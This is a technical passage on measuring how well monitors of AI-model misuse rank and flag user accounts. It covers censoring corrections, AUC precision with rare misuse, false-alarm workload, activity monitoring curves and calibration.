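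In the example with eight accounts, one reason may be that the correction only changes the weights of B, A and C, whose misuse was observed, and never uses the scores of E and H. If E and H had misused the model immediately after leaving, the true concordance index for the day 0 scores would be 19/25, or 0.76, because both had higher scores than most accounts still open. But the corrected index falls from 0.65 to 0.59 as the assumed dependence gets stronger.

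A copula that doesn't depend on the score can't correct for removals that the score caused. In the 10,000-account example, the provider removed the 900 accounts before any misuse, so every later misuse event gets the same weight whatever the value of τ, and the index stays at about 0.65 after the correction.

#### Recent work on ranking measures

da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, applied the copula version of Uno's index to a published model of hard-drive failure. They tried a range of values for τ because they couldn't estimate it. The index was 0.868 with no dependence, fell to about 0.80 once τ passed 0.25, and then stayed there up to 0.75. So even strong dependence left the model well above chance.

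This gives misuse monitors little reassurance, because no drive left the data without failing in its first three years, and the working drives were all more than seven years old. By contrast, a provider loses its most suspicious accounts from its data in the first days. da Silva and Alvares also found that the choice of software matters more when censoring is dependent. In simulated data with τ = 0.5, the ordinary version of Uno's index was too high by 0.135 in one Python package and by 0.066 in another, because the packages estimate the censoring weights differently.

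*Likelihood-based Modeling of Covariate-Specific Time-Dependent ROC Curves* sketches an extension that includes the score. It would model the score, event time and censoring time jointly, then derive the ROC curve from that model. The data can determine the dependence between the two times if the analyst assumes a specific distribution for each, such as log-normal, but those assumptions then supply information that the data lack. A provider that removes accounts in batches or at a fixed threshold will produce removal times that don't follow any such smooth distribution.

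In their later position paper, Lillelund and colleagues concede that the choice of copula is a strong assumption that researchers usually can't verify, and that little theory shows when the copula measures are reliable. They list bounds and sensitivity analysis among the other ways to handle dependent censoring.

The most useful sensitivity analysis for a misuse monitor probably varies the share of removed accounts that would have misused the model, instead of τ, which few people could guess. Suppose a provider requires an AUC of at least 0.85. In the 10,000-account example, the monitor meets this standard if at least 30% of the 900 removed accounts would have misused the model. Reviewers who have read those accounts' logs can argue about whether 30% is realistic.

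## Rare misuse, false alarms and warning time

A provider that requires an AUC of at least 0.85 needs enough misuse events to tell whether its monitor meets that standard. If one account in 10,000 misuses the model, 200,000 accounts contain only about 20 cases, and the precision of the AUC depends almost entirely on those 20.

### How precise an AUC is with 20 cases

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the usual formula. For a true AUC of θ, with *n*₁ cases and *n*₀ controls, the standard error is

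SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) ).

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two random cases both outscore one random control, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random case outscores two random controls. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For an AUC of 0.85, *Q*₁ is 0.739 and *Q*₂ is 0.781.

With unlimited controls, only the last term matters:

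SE = √( (*Q*₂ − θ²) / *n*₁ ) = √( (0.781 − 0.7225) / 20 ) = 0.054.

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.96, so the provider couldn't tell a mediocre monitor from an excellent one. The formula makes sense because the AUC is the average, over cases, of the share of controls that each case outscores. These shares have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so averaging 20 of them gives a standard error of 0.24/√20.

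| Cases | Controls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.056 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.054 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.024 |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.011 |

Once there are a few hundred harmless accounts, a million more therefore add almost no precision. For a given number of events, the simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* did give slightly more precise estimates when the outcome was rare, probably because the total sample was larger.

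Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the assumed score distributions hardly affected the standard error. But they didn't consider a monitor like the one described earlier, which identifies half of all misusers perfectly, ranks the other half no better than chance and has an AUC of 0.75. With 20 cases, the formula gives a standard error of 0.063, while the true figure is 0.072. Calculating the standard deviation of the shares directly from the data avoids this underestimate.

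### Resampling accounts instead of scores

Most evaluators would use a bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the AUC for each. The standard error can depend heavily on whether they draw whole accounts or individual scores. If 20 misusers each have ten weekly scores, treating those 200 scores as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.054 to 0.017. But if each account's score barely changes from week to week, the extra scores add almost no information.

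*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compares resampling single tests with resampling whole pigs, in simulations of 100 pigs with six blood tests each. When nearly all the variation was between pigs and each pig's infection status stayed the same, resampling single tests gave 95% intervals that contained the true AUC only 55% of the time. Resampling whole pigs, with all their tests, raised this to 94%, and the intervals were more than twice as wide. When repeated tests of the same pig were almost independent, both methods worked.

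Misuse scores are probably closer to the bad case, because an account's consecutive scores often draw on the same history. Pang and colleagues note that pROC, a popular R package, resamples single observations, so an evaluator with repeated scores has to resample by account outside the package.

### What large weights do to precision

Weights that correct for departures and removals make the AUC less precise. A rough guide is the effective number of cases,

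*n*_eff = (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*²,

which equals the actual number if all the weights are the same. Suppose one of 20 cases has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1. The effective number is then 39²/419, or 3.6, and the standard error for an AUC of 0.85 rises to about 0.13.

In the 10,000-account example, the provider removed 900 high scorers and observed 130 misusers, 40 with a weight of 10 and 90 with a weight of 1. These 130 give about as much precision as 59 equally weighted cases, whereas leaving every account open would have provided 490. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

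### Comparing two monitors on the same accounts

A provider usually wants to know whether a new monitor beats the old one. Testing both on the same accounts helps, because an unusually easy or hard set of misusers affects both AUCs. The standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁SE₂ ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.054, the difference has one of 0.077 when *r* is 0, but only 0.034 when *r* is 0.8.

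Hanley and McNeil calculated that detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, with 80% probability, takes 176 cases and 176 controls for each test. They warn that this applies only if each test has its own subjects. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), accounts for the correlation *r* between the two AUC estimates when both tests use the same subjects. If the true AUCs were 0.85 and 0.90 and controls were unlimited, an evaluator would need about 250 cases for each monitor if the cases were separate, but only about 53 in total if both monitors scored the same cases and *r* were 0.8.

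Comparing two monitors requires no special software. For each misuser, the evaluator finds the share of controls that the misuser outscores under each monitor, then subtracts the old monitor's share from the new one's. The average of these differences is the gain in AUC, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of misusers is approximately its standard error. If the provider used one of the monitors to decide which accounts to remove, the comparison also requires the removal weights.

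### Ten thousand alarms for eighty misusers

A monitor can fail in practice even when its AUC has been measured precisely. If 100 of a million accounts will misuse the model, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 80 of them, along with about 10,000 accounts that won't.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
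| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Only 0.79% of the flagged accounts, or one in 126, belong to misusers. If the scores of misusers and harmless accounts followed bell curves of equal width, this monitor would have an AUC of about 0.99. A team that reads 50 accounts a day would need more than six months to read all the flagged accounts. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to misusers at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%.

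How much these false alarms matter depends on what follows an alarm. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* notes that automatically flagging possible fraud is usually not the last step. Reviewing 126 accounts to find one person planning a serious attack may well be worthwhile, but automatically banning all 126 would be much harder to defend.

Medical researchers call precision the positive predictive value (PPV). *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, which tests methods for spotting disease outbreaks, considers it particularly important when outbreaks are infrequent. For a score that changes over time, it needs a landmark time *s* and a window *w*:

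PPV(*s*, *w*) = P(*T* ≤ *s* + *w* | *M*(*s*) > *c*, *T* > *s*).

If *p* is the share of at-risk accounts that misuse the model in the window, this equals

PPV = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

Unlike the AUC, the predictive value falls directly with *p*, and *p* is smaller for shorter windows. If one account in 10,000 misuses the model over 26 weeks, about one in 260,000 does so in any given week. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the predictive value for a one-week window is 0.03%. With a short window, an alarm also counts as false if the misuse comes a day after the window closes.

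### Looking only at low false-positive rates

The full AUC gives most of its weight to thresholds that no provider would use. An example is the comparison between the monitor that recognises only half of the misusers and one that spreads all of them evenly among the top-scoring half of harmless accounts.

| Monitor | AUC | Misusers found among 100, with 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on half the misusers | 0.75 | 50 |
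| Vague about all of them | 0.75 | Fewer than 1 |

The simplest remedy is to report sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, here 0.1%. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss this sensitivity as a single index and show how to calculate its confidence limits. The alternative is a partial AUC. Dividing it by the highest false-positive rate it covers gives the average sensitivity over that range. That average is 50% for the first monitor and 0.1% for the second.

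Review capacity should determine the maximum false-positive rate included in a partial AUC. A limit of 10% may be reasonable in a laboratory test on conversations, but it would allow 100,000 false alarms among a million accounts.

These measures need more data than the full AUC. With 20 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Extra harmless accounts also become useful again, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% among 10,000 such accounts depends on only the ten with the highest scores.

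### False alarms that accumulate

So far the monitor has looked at each account once. If it gives each harmless account a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, and the weeks are independent, the share flagged at least once within 26 weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁶ = 23%.

That is about 230,000 of the million accounts. A landmark AUC can't detect this because it compares accounts at each time separately. Its value each week would be the same whether the monitor flagged the same 1% of accounts every time or a different 1%, although in the first case only 1% of harmless accounts would ever be flagged.

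Real monitors are likely to fall somewhere in between, because false alarms cluster among certain users, such as security testers and crime novelists. Suppose 2% of harmless accounts have a 40% chance of an alarm each week and the rest have a 0.2% chance. The weekly rate is still 1%, but only about 7% of harmless accounts receive an alarm within 26 weeks. The 2% with the high alarm rate receive about ten each. Evaluators can count the accounts flagged at least once and should publish that figure next to the weekly rate.

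In an example from engineering, the monitor in *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) checked 20 connections in 151 overlapping time windows. The threshold was strict for a single check, yet the monitor raised a false alarm in 90% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring warning signs to persist for longer cut this to 10%, but the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

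Repeated checks, like extra messages, can make a useless monitor seem good. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) describes a monkey that raises alarms at random with probability α at each time step. If any alarm within *W* steps counts as a hit, the monkey's hit rate is 1 − (1 − α)^*W*. With weekly steps and *W* = 26, it detects 23% of events at a false-alarm rate of 1% a week, and the area under its curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate is 26/27, or 0.96. An evaluator who counts hits this way should compare the monitor's area with the monkey's instead of with 0.5.

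### Activity monitoring

In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) proposed a framework for evaluating systems that monitor many streams of behaviour and should raise an alarm soon after something important begins. The framework came from work on mobile-phone cloning, in which a criminal programs a stolen customer identity into another phone and makes calls that are billed to the customer.

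In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) found that any classifier of single calls that caught a significant number of defrauded accounts also produced too many false alarms, because honest customers sometimes make strange calls. They therefore combined each account's calls into "account-days" and compared each day with that customer's normal behaviour. For example, a call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but might be very strange for a customer in Boston.

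Provost (2001), in slides also titled *Activity Monitoring*, says that a good evaluation has to include a benefit for correct alarms and a penalty for false ones. The benefit is a function *s*(τ, α, *H*, *D*), where τ is when the activity began, α is the alarm, *H* is the history of earlier alarms and *D* is the data on the account. The penalty is a function *f*(α, *H*, *D*). An alarm is thus worth more if it comes early, and a second alarm about an account that a reviewer is already reading may be worth nothing. Provost also recommends counting false alarms per unit of time, since a monitor could otherwise look better or worse just because the evaluator watched for longer.

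The shape of *s* would differ between kinds of misuse. With a cloned phone or a spam account, each day of delay does a little more harm, so a late alarm still has some value. If the misuse event is the first successful step towards a pathogen, an alarm a minute afterwards may be worth very little.

#### The curve of timeliness against false alarms

The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the average time to detection against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Researchers who monitor disease outbreaks use it widely because, according to *EigenEvent* (2014), an ROC curve doesn't evaluate how quickly a system detects an outbreak.

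For serious misuse, plotting days of warning before the event is more useful than plotting days of delay after it. The points below are from such a curve for the eight accounts. A missed misuser is given zero days of warning, only the first alarm on each account counts, and E and H are treated as harmless. The five accounts without observed misuse were open for a total of 120 days.

| Flag accounts scoring at least | Average warning, in days | False alarms per 100 account-days |
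|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 3.3 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds a warning about A without any new false alarms. If every alarm counted instead of only the first on each account, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 30 would double to 6.7, since D, E and H all score 30 or more repeatedly.

Rates like these need to be converted into workload. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* uses a false-alarm rate of 0.001 a day, or about one false alarm every three years for a single series of disease counts. At the same rate per account, a million accounts would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* also plots delay against yearly caseload, which the head of a review team could use directly.

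The curve depends heavily on how the evaluator treats missed events. The Ross River study calculates timeliness only for outbreaks that its methods detected. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* assigns each missed outbreak a delay of 28 days, and *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) assigns it the full length of the outbreak. If a monitor detects one event in ten immediately and misses the other nine, its average delay is zero under the Ross River rule and about 25 days under the 28-day rule. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) avoids the problem with two graphs. One plots false alarms against missed alarms, and the other plots false alarms against delay at the threshold that misses 5% of faults.

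Alarms that come too early are also hard to score. Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues set the delay to zero if the first alarm came before the outbreak started, but they also counted such alarms as false (*A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, 2020). For an account monitor, an alarm would have to count as a warning only if it came within a set period before the misuse, such as 30 days. Otherwise the monitor could get credit for flagging someone months before that person had any harmful plan.

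| | Time-dependent ROC curve | Activity monitoring curve |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Share of cases flagged | How early the alarm comes |
| Cost | Share of controls flagged at one time | False alarms per unit of time |
| Repeated alarms | Not counted | Counted under a rule the evaluator chooses |
| Accounts that leave | Weights can correct for them | No standard correction |

The ROC curve is better for judging whether the score is informative, and the activity monitoring curve is better for choosing a threshold and planning staffing. But warning time can be measured only if the misuse happens. If the provider removes an account immediately after an alarm, there is no misuse date to count back from. The activity monitoring curve therefore leaves out the most successful alarms, those that prevent misuse, unless the provider tested the score before acting on it.

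### Whether the probabilities are right

Some decisions need a probability, not just a ranking. Suppose a monitor gives each of the 10,079 flagged accounts an 8% chance of misuse. The provider would expect about 800 misusers but find only 80. Dividing all the predictions by ten would fix the calibration without changing the AUC.

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, as *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* explains. For a landmark time *s* and a predicted probability π of misuse in the window, the formula is

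BS(*s*, *w*) = E[ (1(*s* < *T* ≤ *s* + *w*) − π)² | *T* > *s* ].

A lower Brier score is better, but when misuse is rare, the raw score barely reflects how well a monitor finds misusers. Predicting a risk of one in 10,000 for every account gives a score of 0.0001. Correctly giving flagged accounts a risk of 0.79% and the others 0.002% improves that score by only 0.6%, even though the monitor finds 80% of the misusers. Comparing predicted and observed misuse within bands of risk is easier to interpret. When accounts leave early, the Brier score usually needs censoring weights too, as Lillelund and colleagues note, so using it does not avoid the problem of removals.

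Calibration also takes more events to measure than discrimination does. In a worked example in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, 149 events were enough to estimate the concordance index with a 95% interval 0.1 wide. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, took 408 events for an interval 0.3 wide.

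The concordance index has a more basic flaw when the goal is to predict risk within a fixed period, because a prediction can score higher than the true risk. A measure is proper for this purpose if that can't happen. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, proved that the cumulative/dynamic AUC is proper and the concordance index is not. In their counterexample, everyone has the same risk of an event by time 1, but a marker affects when the event tends to happen. Because the true risk is the same for everyone, its concordance is 50%. A model that used the marker had a concordance of 61.9%, although it was useless for predicting who would have the event by time 1.

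A simpler version uses two equal-sized groups of accounts, each with a 50% chance of misuse by day 30. Misuse always occurs on day 5 in one group and on day 25 in the other. Ranking the early group higher gives a concordance index of 0.60 but an AUC at day 30 of 0.50. If the chance of misuse in each group were 1%, the index would be only 0.501, because hardly any pairs would contain two misusers. This objection therefore matters little in practice when misuse is rare, provided the index and the prediction end on the same day.

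The time limit still matters when events are rare. In kidney-cancer data that Blanche and colleagues analysed, the AUC at five years was 0.813 and the weighted concordance index up to five years was 0.812. Over the full 17 years of follow-up, the index for the same five-year predictions was 0.672.
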